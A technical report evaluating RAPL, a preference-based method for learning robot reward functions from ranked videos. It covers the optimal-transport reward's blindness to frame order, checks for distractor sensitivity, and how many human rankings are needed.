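*Teach a Robot to FISH* (2023), by some of the same researchers, used one minute of demonstrations to train a small correction on top of an imperfect existing policy. It improved on earlier methods across three types of robot, and its tests of individual design choices showed that a stable representation was important. Tian and colleagues report that FISH also adjusted its encoder by behavior cloning, and that replacing that encoder with the general-purpose MVP encoder reduced success to nearly zero.

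ROT and FISH show that transport rewards can work on physical robots when the encoder suits the task. But training an encoder by behavior cloning requires the expert's actions, which ordinary videos don't record. It also teaches the encoder nothing about bad behavior, since every demonstration is good. RAPL's rankings require only videos, and they include poor attempts as well as good ones.

### The same frames in the wrong order

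Optimal transport ignores the order of a video's frames, so shuffling them never changes the distance. Reversing the robot's video in the two-frame example swaps the rows of the cost table. The best plan now pairs the first frame of each video with the second frame of the other, the total is still 0.15, and the two rewards become −0.10 and −0.05. The policy's objective gives later rewards slightly less weight, but with γ = 0.99 the forward and backward videos score −0.149 and −0.1495, a difference far too small to teach the robot an order.

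Suppose an expert video shows a drawer closed, then half open, then fully open. A robot that pulls the drawer open and then pushes it halfway shut produces the frames closed, open, half open. The two sets of frames are identical, so the distance is zero, and the robot gets a perfect score for leaving the drawer half open. A policy may learn to exploit such loopholes, as a later section discusses.

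Timing still affects the distance through the share of each video spent in each situation. If the expert spends 10% of the video gripping the handle and the robot spends 30%, a fifth of the robot's weight has to be matched to expert frames that look different. The reward therefore penalizes differences in how long each stage takes, but not in when it happens.

Ignoring temporal order did less harm in some earlier work. The numerical states in the walking experiments include velocities, so a single state distinguishes a leg swinging forward from one swinging back. ROT's observations are stacks of consecutive images, which also show movement. Walking repeats the same poses with every stride, so their order over the whole episode matters little. Physical constraints also enforce some of the order, since a drawer must be half open before it is fully open. RAPL's encoder, however, takes one still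 image at a time, and its tasks are not cyclical.

People's rankings can't fix this. Even if an owner ranks the drawer video that ends fully open above the one that ends half open, training can't separate them. Both contain the same images, so the distance between them is zero whatever the encoder's weights are. The encoder would need several consecutive frames as input, or the way distance is calculated would have to change.

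### Putting the order back

The simplest fix is to compare each frame with the same-numbered frame in the other video. Peng and colleagues used such a time-locked reward in 2018 to teach movements to simulated characters. Dadashi and colleagues object that this kind of reward is hard to generalize when the starting situation varies.

Other repairs allow some flexibility in timing. *Temporal optimal transport* keeps the plan but allows matches only between frames at roughly the same point in the two videos. *Dynamic time warping* lets one frame match several neighboring frames, so either video can run slower than the other, but matches can never go backwards in time.

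To compare them, take an expert video with four stages, A, B, C and D, of ten frames each. Matching two frames costs 0 if they show the same stage and 1 if they don't. One robot does everything right but lingers in stage A for three extra frames, so its video ends after seven frames of stage D. Another robot does stage C before stage B. The table counts the mismatched pairs in the cheapest matching:

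| Rule | Robot that lingers | Robot with stages swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 3 | 0 |
| Same frame number | 9 | 20 |
| Transport within 5 frames | 9 | 10 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 20 |

Ordinary transport ranks the two robots in the wrong order. The time window corrects the order, but only by a small margin, and if the window grows to ten frames, the swap is again not penalized. A window therefore suits tasks in which the robot and the expert move at similar speeds. Dynamic time warping separates the two robots best.

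Another option is to keep optimal transport but compare short runs of frames instead of single ones. The cost of matching two runs is the average cost of matching their frames in order. In the drawer example, with a cost of 0 for the same drawer position and 1 for a different one, using runs of two frames raises the bad video's cost from 0 to 0.5, while a correct copy's cost stays at 0. This change doesn't require a new encoder.

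An *ordered-coverage* reward replaces the plan with checkpoints, which are moments in the expert's video, and scores how well the robot has reached all of them in order. A checkpoint's score is the similarity between the robot's frame and that checkpoint, multiplied by the best score the robot has already achieved on the previous checkpoint. If each stage has one checkpoint, and similarity is 1 within a stage and 0.2 between stages, the lingering robot scores 1 and the robot with swapped stages scores 0.2.

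But the basic version ignores what happens between checkpoints. A robot could cut through an off-limits zone on its way to all four without losing any score, whereas optimal transport counts every frame against the score. That is a serious drawback for the preferences RAPL is meant to learn, which are often about things the robot should avoid. Combining a transport cost for every frame with a coverage score for the sequence would be worth trying.

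Respecting order has not always helped in practice. Haldar and colleagues chose the Sinkhorn distance for ROT, citing a comparison by Cohen and colleagues in which it led to more efficient learning than other ways of aligning a robot's behavior with an expert's, including versions of time warping. But benchmarks for this kind of imitation rely heavily on walking and balancing, where order matters least, so the result may not hold for a robot that has to open a box before reaching into it.

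*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (September 2026) concerns transport rewards computed online for imitation learning. *FOCUS* (October 2026) uses optimal transport to supervise imitation from observations, meaning recordings without the expert's actions.

Anyone who changes the distance in RAPL should change it in both the encoder's training and the reward. The rankings train the encoder on transport distances. If the reward then used time warping, it could order the videos differently, and training would not have corrected that order. The simplest check is to reorder the stages of one expert video and score it against the original. If the score doesn't change but the owner cares about the order of the stages, the distance needs to be changed before anyone collects rankings.

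## Testing whether the reward ignores distractors

Training a policy is the slowest way to discover that a reward depends on block color. Faster checks need only the encoder and some videos, and an owner can run most of them in a few hours. Each check misses some problems, so a reward can pass one and still steer the robot toward red blocks. Tian and colleagues ran several of these checks on RAPL in simulation and also trained policies.

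### Four tasks and a simulated person

In each task, a robot pushes objects to a goal region. Two tasks take place in X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional world, and two use a simulated Franka arm at a table.

| Task | What the simulated person wants | Numbers describing the scene to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding (X-Magical) | Keep the robot and the object out of an off-limits zone | 7 |
| Grouping (X-Magical) | Push two objects to the goal together | 9 |
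| Grouping (arm) | Push two objects to the goal together | 18 |
| Clutter (arm) | Push two rectangular blocks together and leave four cubes alone, whatever their colors | 34 |

The ground-truth formula at the start of this report is for the clutter task. Both grouping tasks use that formula without its last term, which penalizes moving the cubes. The avoiding task uses the formula with the penalty of 2 for coming too close to the zone. The clutter task is also physically harder. The gripper can't push a rectangular block steadily, so the arm has to grasp one block and push the other with it.

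The simulated person ranks 150 triplets of videos in each task. Tian and colleagues then trained policies on RAPL's reward and on several others, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm throughout:

- The ground-truth reward shows how well a policy can do when the reward is right.
- Direct reward prediction learns from the same 150 triplets as RAPL.
- In X-Magical, a TCC encoder trained on 500 demonstrations provides a reward equal to minus the distance from a goal image.
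- With the arm, RAPL's transport reward runs on other encoders: TCC (again with 500 demonstrations), ImageNet, R3M, MVP, and a version of MVP trained further on images of the task.

All the transport rewards use ten expert videos. A run counts as a success if the robot completes the task with a high ground-truth reward.

### Change the distractor and nothing else

The simplest check is to copy a video, change only the distractor, and compare the two total rewards. If the distractor is color, a reward that ignores it gives both videos the same total. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) sets the same standard for rewards that score language models' answers, where a typical distractor is answer length.

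The totals can differ, as long as the difference is smaller than the one caused by the smallest change the person would mind. If recoloring the blocks lowers the total by 0.02 and letting them drift 5 cm apart lowers it by 0.05, the gap still affects the reward more than the color does. If the two reductions were swapped, a tidy push with the wrong colors would score below a sloppy one with the right colors.

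In a simulator, the copy is easy to make by replaying the episode with new colors. On a physical robot, the owner can replay the recorded arm motion with repainted blocks. The blocks won't slide exactly the same way twice, so the owner should also replay the motion with the original blocks to see how much the total reward varies by chance.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, a study of software that plays Atari games, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) explain why it's better to change the scene than to edit the pixels. Blurring or masking part of an image produces pictures that the game could never show, and the network's output on them may mean little. They also warn about "fat-hand" changes, which accidentally alter something relevant. For example, replacing a red block with a heavier blue one changes how the block moves as well as its color.

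It also matters which object changes color. Suppose the wall is green in one video and white in another, and the encoder gives wall color its own number in the embedding. With squared distances, the wall color then lowers the reward for every frame by the same amount. The robot can't change the wall color, so the best behavior stays the same. The mistake does harm when someone uses the reward to compare videos from different rooms. Sensitivity to block color is worse, because the robot can choose which block to push. The more revealing test therefore swaps the colors of a cube and a rectangular block, so that an encoder that tracks color will follow the wrong object.

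Hwang and colleagues tried such a swap in one of their image-based tasks, where the robot should pull the larger of two cubes. An ordinary preference-trained reward ordered every test pair correctly when the larger cube had its usual color. After the swap, its accuracy was 0.053, so it was following color about 95% of the time. Testing on new videos from the same collection would not have revealed this, and the check on 30 held-out rankings suggested earlier has the same limit. Backgrounds can also mislead a reward. In a simulated pushing task, the preferred videos had a blue background and the others a gray one. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the ordinary reward's accuracy was 0.233.

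Testing RAPL requires scoring a video and its recolored copy against the same expert video, because RAPL normally scores each video against the closest of its expert videos. If half the experts show red blocks and half show blue ones, a red video matches a red expert and its blue copy matches a blue expert, so the total reward doesn't change even if the encoder is very sensitive to color. The reward would then drop suddenly for green blocks. Ten expert videos can't cover every case, since six objects in three colors allow 729 combinations.

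Matched videos only test the distractors someone thought to vary. Even for those distractors, if the reward puts none of 20 pairs in the wrong order, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 pairs with no errors.

A reward can also fail this check and still train a good policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward for a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. The agent covers the block when it arrives, so the learned reward gave about 1 whenever no goal block was visible. In hand-made tests, it gave about 1 instead of 0 when the goal was removed, and about 0 instead of 1 when there were goals in both corners and the agent was on one of them. Yet in a world with two goals, policies trained on this reward did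 almost as well as policies trained on the true one. The learned reward would fail completely in a world containing an object that deletes the goals, because the agent would head straight for that object. A failed matched-video test therefore shows that the reward depends on the wrong thing, but not whether that dependence harms the robot.

### Compare the learned reward with a known one

When a ground-truth reward exists, researchers can check whether the learned reward rises and falls with it. Tian and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists of numbers and ignores how large the numbers are. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. For instance, if the true reward rises over five frames and the learned reward ranks the frames in the same order except that it swaps the last two, the correlation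 is 0.9.

They calculated the correlation between the two rewards over time and averaged it across 100 videos for each task:

| Reward | Grouping (arm) | Clutter (arm) |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| MVP, trained further on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| MVP | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| ImageNet | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| R3M | 0.03 | −0.17 |

RAPL's correlation was as high with the colored distractors as without them, while direct prediction's fell by about a third. This is only indirect evidence that RAPL learned to ignore color, because the clutter task also adds four cubes and requires grasping, either of which could have hurt direct prediction. On a different arm, the Kuka, RAPL's correlation in the grouping task was 0.47, still the highest of the six.

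A correlation within each video can't detect a distractor that stays constant for the whole video. Take two videos of identical behavior with different wall colors:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, both videos | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | |
| Learned reward, white wall | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Learned reward, green wall | −8 | −7 | −6 | −5 | −4 | 1 |

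The correlation is perfect in both videos, but the learned reward totals −30 for the green video and −15 for the white one. Pooling frames from many videos before computing the correlation would reveal this difference, and so would ranking whole videos by their total reward.

Owners also have no ground-truth formula to compare the learned reward with. Michaud and colleagues raise this objection to all such comparisons, since people only need to learn a reward when they can't write one down. An owner can still measure part of what they want, such as the gap between two blocks in each frame, and correlate the reward with that.

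A reward that ranks videos accurately doesn't guarantee a good policy. Mattson and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well several learned rewards ordered 400 test videos. A network trained to recognize images of the finished task scored 0.61. A version of temporal cycle-consistency (TCC) that aligns only videos of similar quality scored 0.52 but produced much better policies. The researchers suggest that a reward can match the true reward almost everywhere and still be wrong in a small region that the robot has to pass through.

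### Look at the transport plans

When two videos match well, their transport plan forms a bright diagonal on a grid, because both videos pass through the same stages in the same order. Tian and colleagues drew these grids for one preferred and one disliked video of the arm grouping task. RAPL's encoder produced a diagonal for the preferred video and an even spread for the disliked one. The plans from TCC and MVP were blurry for both videos, which suggests that those encoders could not distinguish the two behaviors.

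The pictures of the transport plan are easy to misread because the plan looks even whenever every match has about the same cost, whether high or low. A disliked video that resembles no expert frame gives an even plan and a low reward. An encoder that gives every image the same embedding also gives an even plan, but with the highest possible reward. The plan therefore has to be read alongside the average cost.

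The Sinkhorn constant ε can also cause blur, because it spreads the plan more when an encoder's costs are small. This could explain some of the blur in the TCC and MVP pictures. Dividing each cost table by its average before computing the plan would make the pictures comparable.

Finally, a sharp diagonal does not show whether the reward ignores constant distractors. In the two-frame example from the previous section, suppose a change of wall color adds 0.3 to all four costs. The plan stays the same, but the distance between the videos rises from 0.15 to 0.45.

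Two pictures are also a small sample, so a better summary is the share of the plan's weight that lies within a few frames of the diagonal, averaged over many videos. For two 100-frame videos, a plan that spreads its weight evenly puts 10.7% of it within five frames of the diagonal, while a perfect frame-by-frame match puts all of it there. This measure will underrate a preferred video that runs slower than the expert's.

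### Probe the embedding for features

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a known feature, such as the gap between the blocks, from the embedding. SIRL's feature prediction error and the earlier check on the frozen network both used probes. Here, probes can show what the trained layer keeps in its 32 numbers. Ideally, a linear probe can recover the gap but not the color.

The fit needs many images. A linear fit with 32 inputs explains, on average, about 82% of the variation in pure noise if it uses 40 images, and about 8% if it uses 400. Scores should always come from images not used in the fit.

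If a probe can't recover the gap from the embedding, that is strong evidence of a problem. Recovering the color is much weaker evidence, because a probe can amplify faint signals. In the background example, w = 0.1 made the background small enough to be harmless, but a probe would multiply it by ten and recover the background perfectly. The distance between embeddings doesn't rescale features this way, so for distractors it's better to measure how far the embedding moves when the color changes and compare that with how far it moves when the gap changes by 5 cm.

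A linear probe can also miss a distractor that matters. If the embedding places red and blue blocks at one end of a line and green ones at the other, a fit to a scale running from red through green to blue finds no relationship, even though swapping a red block for a green one moves the embedding a long way. A separate yes-or-no fit for each color avoids this problem. Tian and colleagues report no feature probes for RAPL, and they use "linear probe" to mean the step that produces their attention maps.

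### View attention maps

An attention map colors each part of an image by how much it contributes to the embedding. Tian and colleagues apply the trained linear layer separately to each of the 49 cells in ResNet-18's grid and average its 32 outputs to get the cell's brightness.

In the arm experiments, RAPL's attention map was brightest on the objects, the point of contact and the goal region. With the same 150 rankings, direct prediction's map highlighted the arm and the background. With 300, its attention moved slightly toward the objects but stayed high on the arm. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that direct prediction had learned spurious correlations.

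Research on similar pictures, usually called *saliency maps*, gives reasons for caution. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some popular methods produce maps that depend neither on the network nor on the data it learned from, and that judging maps by eye can mislead. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods Adebayo's team tested fully passed. In one test, networks trained on handwritten digits with random labels did no better than guessing, yet many methods still produced sensible-looking explanations. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) found that numerical scores for the maps are unreliable too.

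Researchers have also drawn stronger conclusions from saliency maps than the maps support. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing networks from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had any further experimental support. One well-known claim is that a network playing Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, learns to aim at a tunnel through the wall. The map is bright around the tunnel, but when they mirrored the bricks so that the tunnel was on the other side, the bright patch did not follow it.

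RAPL's maps pass one of the basic tests, because they look different from direct prediction's maps even though the two methods differ only in the last layer. The maps must therefore reflect what that layer learned from the rankings. A simple additional test would be to replace the trained layer with random weights and draw the map again. If the blocks are still highlighted, that part of the map comes from the ImageNet network.

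But the maps can't show whether the encoder ignores color. They show which parts of the image the encoder uses, not what information it takes from them. A block's color and position come from the same pixels, so an encoder that tracks only color and one that tracks only position would both produce maps that highlight the blocks. The maps are better suited to distractors that occupy their own part of the image, such as the arm or a poster on the wall.

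Averaging the 32 numbers can also hide a cell's contribution. If a cell adds 4 to one number of the embedding and subtracts 4 from another, the average of its contribution is zero and the cell looks dark, although it moves the embedding by 5.7 units. Using the length of each cell's contribution instead of the average would prevent this.

Michaud and colleagues show that the maps can still be useful. They found from their maps that a reward trained on the Atari game Seaquest depended mostly on the score display, which was unintended. When they removed the display, the learned reward became much noisier. They recommend using maps to find features the reward may wrongly depend on, then testing those features with controlled changes. For a robot, an unexpectedly bright patch of wall on the map is a good reason to film two matched videos that differ only in what is on that wall.

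### Train a policy

The last check, training policies on the learned reward, takes the most resources and is closest to what the robot's owner cares about. In X-Magical, RAPL's policies succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding and about 60% at grouping, comparable to policies trained on the ground-truth reward. With the robot arm, they succeeded about 70% of the time at grouping and about 65% in clutter, again close to the policies trained on the ground-truth reward. Policies trained on the other learned rewards rarely succeeded more than about 10% of the time with the arm.

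RAPL's reward even trained policies faster than the ground-truth reward. In the avoiding task, policies reached 70% success after 10 rounds of training with RAPL's reward, but took 100 rounds with the ground-truth reward. This is probably because matching an expert video guides the robot at every step, while the ground-truth reward depends only on the distance to the goal and whether the object is too near the zone.

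A robot can have a low success rate either because the reward is wrong or because the training algorithm failed to find a good policy. Michaud and colleagues point out that you often can't tell which by watching the robot. Tian and colleagues checked this for direct prediction by plotting its learned reward next to the true success rate. After 350 rounds, the learned reward was high but true success was still near zero, so the algorithm was working but optimizing the wrong reward.

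TCC's poor results might also have come from a faulty setup. To check, Tian and colleagues removed the grouping preference from the X-Magical task, so that only progress mattered, and trained RAPL on 150 new rankings. TCC, trained on 500 demonstrations, reached about the same final success rate as RAPL, although RAPL's training was more stable. TCC's failure in the original task therefore comes from not capturing the grouping preference.

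Direct prediction did much better in X-Magical than with the arm. Tian and colleagues call it a competitive baseline there, and in their example videos its rewards were nearly as good as RAPL's. A plausible explanation is that X-Magical's flat, simple images contain few irrelevant features, while the arm's images show a large moving robot whether the outcome is good or bad. If so, RAPL's advantage should grow as scenes become more complex, but two kinds of scene are too few to establish a trend.

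### What the simulations leave open

The clutter task is RAPL's main test against distractors, but its design makes the test easier than it looks. The policies received the true state of the scene instead of images, so that differences in success would come from the reward alone. This is a sensible control, but the 34 numbers in the clutter state cover only the arm's joint readings, the positions of six objects and their distances from the goal, and leave out color. If the colors changed between episodes, a policy could not have learned to prefer red blocks even if the reward favored them, and a color-sensitive reward would only have added noise. A robot that works from its camera could learn that preference. If each object always had the same color, the test could not separate color from identity.

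The success rates don't isolate the effect of color either. Direct prediction had already failed at grouping with the arm before the researchers added any colored distractors, so its failure in clutter can't be attributed to color. RAPL's success rate dropped slightly, from 70% to 65%, but the ground-truth policy also finished at about 65%, which suggests that the harder task explains the drop. Tian and colleagues report no test in which they changed only the colors.

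Color was also the only planned distractor. Lighting, camera angle and background are more typical problems in a kitchen, and there is no particular reason to expect an encoder trained on rankings from one tabletop to ignore them.

The simulated person is a more generous assumption. It ranks videos by exactly the formula that later defines success, without errors or inconsistency. A real person's rankings would contain errors, which would probably hurt both RAPL and direct prediction, though not necessarily equally.

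Most of the baselines (MVP, R3M and the ImageNet encoder) could not have learned the preference because they received no human judgments about the task. Their failures show that a method needs some information about the preference, but not that rankings are the best source of it. DINO, which learns to discount color, would have been a stronger competitor. Direct prediction is the fairest comparison because it learned from the same rankings, but RAPL also used ten expert videos that direct prediction did not. These may have taken little extra effort to collect, since Tian and colleagues describe them as preferred videos from the ranked collection, but they are additional information about what the person wants.

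### Tests by other groups

The closest independent test is less favorable to RAPL's idea. In the 2024 study, Mattson and colleagues trained an encoder on ranked triplets, as RAPL does, using a method called XTriplets. They used far more training data than Tian and colleagues, with 4,000 training steps of 32 triplets each. The XTriplets policies did about as badly as those from the network that recognizes images of the finished task. Direct prediction, trained on 5,000 comparisons, did much better, and its rewards agreed better with the truth (a Kendall's tau of 0.80, against 0.44).

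Mattson and colleagues' test was not a replication, because they replaced optimal transport with the distance from an average goal image, and their videos came from several robots and included many failures. They suggest that the distance and the video quality may explain the poor result.

The formula that Mattson and colleagues print suggests another explanation for the failure. RAPL requires the middle video to be closer to the best one than the worst video is. The printed formula instead requires the middle video to be closer to the best than to the worst. Suppose three videos have merits of 0, −4 and −5, and an encoder correctly places them on a line by merit. RAPL's condition holds, since 4 is less than 5. The printed condition fails, since the middle video is 4 from the best and only 1 from the worst. With evenly spread merits, half of all correct rankings would push a correct encoder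 in the wrong direction. Their text treats the best video as the reference point, which fits RAPL's version, so the formula could be a misprint. If the code follows the formula, it could explain much of the failure.

More recent work supports parts of the case without testing RAPL. *VLP* (2025) trained a model that links video and language to predict which of two robot videos is better. Its predictions matched the ground truth more often than those derived from R3M, VIP and three other general-purpose encoders or rewards. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that such encoders make poor rewards without further training on preferences.

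The color-swap benchmark by Hwang and colleagues would be a good test for RAPL, and its code is public. RAPL would probably fail the original version too, because color and size always go together in the training videos. A more useful version would give the larger cube the unusual color in, say, one training video in five. RAPL and direct prediction could then learn from the same rankings, and the swapped test set would show which of them needs fewer of these exceptions to stop relying on color.

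## Deciding how many answers to collect

Tian and colleagues trained RAPL's encoder on 25, 50, 100 and 150 ranked triplets and then trained policies for the simulated arm on each of the four rewards. At the pace they reported for a physical robot, 200 rankings a day, an owner would rank about 25 an hour over an eight-hour day, which makes it possible to set the gains against the time they take:

| Rankings | Hours at that rate | Policy success | Gain per extra hour |
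|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | at most about 10% | |
| 25 | 1 | about 45% | at least 35 points |
| 50 | 2 | about 58% | 13 points |
| 100 | 4 | about 65% | 3.5 points |
| 150 | 6 | about 70% | 2.5 points |

The row for zero rankings uses the unadjusted ImageNet encoder with RAPL's distance reward. Most of the gain comes in the first hour. The curve flattens partly because policies trained on the ground-truth reward also reached only about 70%, which leaves little room for improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether a 200th ranking would still improve the reward.

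The table also doesn't show how many rankings it takes before a distractor stops affecting the reward. The results match the grouping task, which has no colored distractors, and Tian and colleagues report the clutter task only with 150 rankings. A real owner will make mistakes, unlike the simulated person, and may well need more rankings.

### Did direct prediction get a fair share of the data?

In the grouping task, Tian and colleagues also gave direct reward prediction 300 rankings, twice as many as RAPL. Its policies improved slightly, and they report that RAPL "outperforms RLHF by 75% with 50% less training data". If this means that RAPL's success rate was 1.75 times as high, direct prediction succeeded about 40% of the time. If it means that direct prediction's success rate was 75% lower than RAPL's, it succeeded about 17.5% of the time. The second reading fits better with a slight improvement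 on a rate of at most 10%.

The "50% less" figure also depends on how comparisons were counted. A ranking of three videos settles three pairs, so 150 rankings contain 450 comparisons. Neither paper states whether the direct prediction baseline trained on all three pairs from each ranking or just one. If it used one, its 300 rankings gave it 300 comparisons, fewer than the 450 in RAPL's 150 rankings, and it discarded more than half of what the person provided. If it used all three, it had every comparison, and the advantage comes from RAPL's method. Anyone repeating the test should use all three.

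### How often the videos contradict a distractor

The number of distractors in the scene and how closely each one correlates with good behavior could both make an owner's job longer. A small calculation suggests that the correlation matters much more.

A distractor might have two values, such as red or blue blocks, and stay the same throughout a video. An encoder that registers only color puts two videos at distance 0 if their colors match and 1 if they don't. A ranking of three videos contradicts this encoder if the worst video matches the best in color and the middle one doesn't, because the encoder then places the worst video closer to the best. If color varies at random, each condition holds half the time, so one triplet in four contradicts the encoder. The chance that none of n triplets contradicts it is 0.75ⁿ, which is 5.6% for 10 triplets and 4.2% for 11.

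Now suppose that 98% of the best and middle videos show red blocks and 98% of the worst videos show blue ones. About 2% of triplets contradict color (0.98 × 0.02), so it takes about 149 triplets to bring the chance that none of them contradicts color below 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is 3 divided by the share of triplets that contradict the distractor.

Extra distractors add far less. With k of them, the chance that at least one survives is at most k times as high, which gives these numbers of triplets:

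| Distractors | 25% of triplets contradict each | 10% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 29 | 149 |
| 10 | 19 | 51 | 263 |
| 100 | 27 | 73 | 377 |

A hundred distractors that vary at random need 27 triplets, while a single one that nearly always accompanies good behavior needs 149.

The table treats each distractor as a separate possible explanation, but an encoder can also register several together, such as color and lighting. Ten distractors form 1,023 combinations, and ruling them all out takes up to 35 random triplets instead of 19. With 100 distractors, it takes up to 252 instead of 27. So the number of distractors does matter when any combination of them could be mistaken for the right answer.

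The calculation also assumes that the triplets are independent, which is doubtful if an owner draws 150 triplets from only 20 videos. It also considers only whether color alone could still explain every ranking. An encoder that registers both the gap and the color can agree with every ranking and still give color too much weight, as happened with the background in the earlier example until w fell below 1/3. For both reasons, these counts are better read as a minimum.

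Mistakes in the answers raise the minimum number needed. In *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) model mistakes by assuming that each correct comparison is reversed with some probability. If that probability is 10%, one contradiction is no longer convincing, but with three contradicting triplets, the chance that most of the answers are wrong falls to 2.8%. To have a 95% chance of seeing three contradictions, an owner needs 23 random triplets, compared with 11 for one contradiction. If only 2% of triplets contradict the distractor, the owner needs 313 instead of 149.

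### What theory predicts

*Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) considers placing n objects in a space of d dimensions using questions of the form "is a closer to b or to c?" It proves that settling every such question takes at least on the order of d × n × log n answers. For 30 objects on a plane, that expression is about 294, though the proof doesn't give the constant in front of it. Thirty objects allow 12,180 questions, but many are redundant because the objects' positions limit the possible answers. If four objects have known positions on a plane, for example, ranking them by distance from a fifth can produce only 18 of the 24 orders, or only 7 if all the objects lie on a line. The proof counts these possible orders as objects are added one at a time. If the questions are chosen at random, the number needed grows like n³, so people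 would have to answer almost all of them.

RAPL can tolerate some wrong predictions, so it doesn't need enough triplets to predict every new one correctly. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of random triplets needed to predict most new triplets from the same source grows like n × d or n², whichever is smaller. If the nearer object is always nearer by a clear margin, about n triplets are enough (ignoring logarithms), whatever the length of the embedding. This is a reason to show owners videos that differ noticeably. In the paper's experiments, which trained ResNet-18 from scratch on standard image collections, error rates were close to the theoretical predictions.

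Both results concern a fixed set of objects, and a new object would need answers of its own. RAPL's encoder has to work on videos that nobody has ranked. The closest match to its situation is the work of Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, where each object comes with p known features and people's answers determine how the features count toward distance:

distance(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)

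K is a p × p matrix, where p is the number of features, and its rank d is the number of independent combinations of features that matter. RAPL's frozen network supplies 512 features, and its trainable layer allows a rank of up to 32. Jain and colleagues show that the number of triplets needed grows roughly like d × p, and their simulations with up to 100 features follow that pattern. The error beyond the best achievable shrinks with the square root of the number of triplets, so halving it takes four times as many triplets.

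These are growth rates, so they can't be used to work out how many answers to collect. If three combinations of RAPL's 512 features matter, the formula for 150 triplets only guarantees a loss within several hundred of the best possible, while guessing gives a loss of 0.69. RAPL evidently does far better than the guarantee, probably because the theory has to allow for arbitrary features and ImageNet features aren't arbitrary.

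Jain and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a person caring about only a few of the features doesn't reduce the number of answers needed beyond the saving from a low rank. But the worst case in their proof gives weight to a quarter of all features, whereas keeping two blocks together presumably involves only a few. In their simulations, a method that assumed few relevant features did better when the assumption was true.

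Their theorem about recovering K itself, rather than predicting answers, supports the point about correlation. Its guarantee loosens with the inverse square of the smallest spread that the features have in any direction. Suppose two features agree in 98% of videos, like the blocks' color and the quality of behavior above. Their correlation is 0.96, so the spread in the direction that separates them is 4% of what it would be if they were unrelated. The guarantee is then at least 625 times looser for the same number of triplets.

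The theory's prediction guarantees apply only to new triplets from the same source, so they don't cover, for example, a kitchen where red blocks no longer accompany good behavior. The theory measures the distance between two points, while RAPL matches all the frames of two videos. It also assumes that mistakes are independent, and it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning will find a good policy. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (2025) removes some other restrictions of the 2017 analysis, which needs a fixed set of objects and more objects than features. It also covers distances that are not linear in the features.

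### Choosing the questions

A random triplet wastes the owner's time if the encoder already predicts the answer. Jamieson and Nowak propose asking a question only when earlier answers don't determine its answer. Their algorithm checks this by searching for two arrangements of the objects that fit the earlier answers, one consistent with a "yes" and the other with a "no". With up to 30 objects in one to three dimensions, it asked far fewer questions than a method that sorted each object's neighbors separately. They expect a version that tolerates mistakes to need log n times as many questions for n objects. They also cite research in which people found such questions extremely tedious, which is likely to cause errors in long sessions.

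*Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) ranks objects by their distance from a reference point, much as RAPL scores videos by their distance from an expert video. Ranking n objects in d dimensions takes slightly more than d × log₂ n well-chosen comparisons on average. For 100 videos in three dimensions, that is about 20 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Random selection needs almost all the pairs, but only because the goal is the exact ranking.

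Other methods choose the question whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty the most, which is the one with the highest *mutual information*. In 2019, *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* described Crowd Kernel Learning, which picks triplets this way, as the state of the art. An owner could approximate it by training five versions of RAPL's linear layer from different random starting weights, then ranking the triplets on which the versions disagree.

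Searching for triplets on which the layers disagree would help most when a distractor closely follows quality. A hundred videos form 161,700 triplets. If 2% of them, or over 3,000, contradict color, random drawing needs 149 triplets for a 95% chance of including one. The search could find one immediately, provided at least one of the five layers tracks the gap between the blocks. If all five track color, they agree everywhere and the search finds nothing. Owners may also find the triplets that divide the layers hard to rank, so they should be free to skip a question.

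### Varying the distractors on purpose

Changing the videos takes even less effort. If the owner tosses a coin before each recording to choose the lighting and block colors, each distractor randomized this way has a 25% contradiction rate, and the owner needs 11 triplets instead of 149.

The owner can also stage a triplet by filming the best and worst behaviors with the same lighting and block colors and changing all of these for the middle behavior. An encoder that registers only distractors will then place the worst video right next to the best, so a single ranking rules out every distractor that changed, alone or in combination. A few such triplets would be worth adding to any set.

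This takes extra filming time, and it works only for distractors that someone thought of. Recording on several days and at different hours gives some protection against the others.

### Pooling people's answers

Nearly everyone agrees that the wall color doesn't matter when a robot moves a mug, so each owner has little reason to teach the robot this separately. *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* (2011) builds a shared measure of similarity from many people's answers about which of two objects is more like a third. Ten owners could likewise rank 15 triplets each, giving 150 to train a shared encoder, and then add rankings about their own tastes. SIRL's user study pooled similarity answers from ten people, which is some evidence that this can work.

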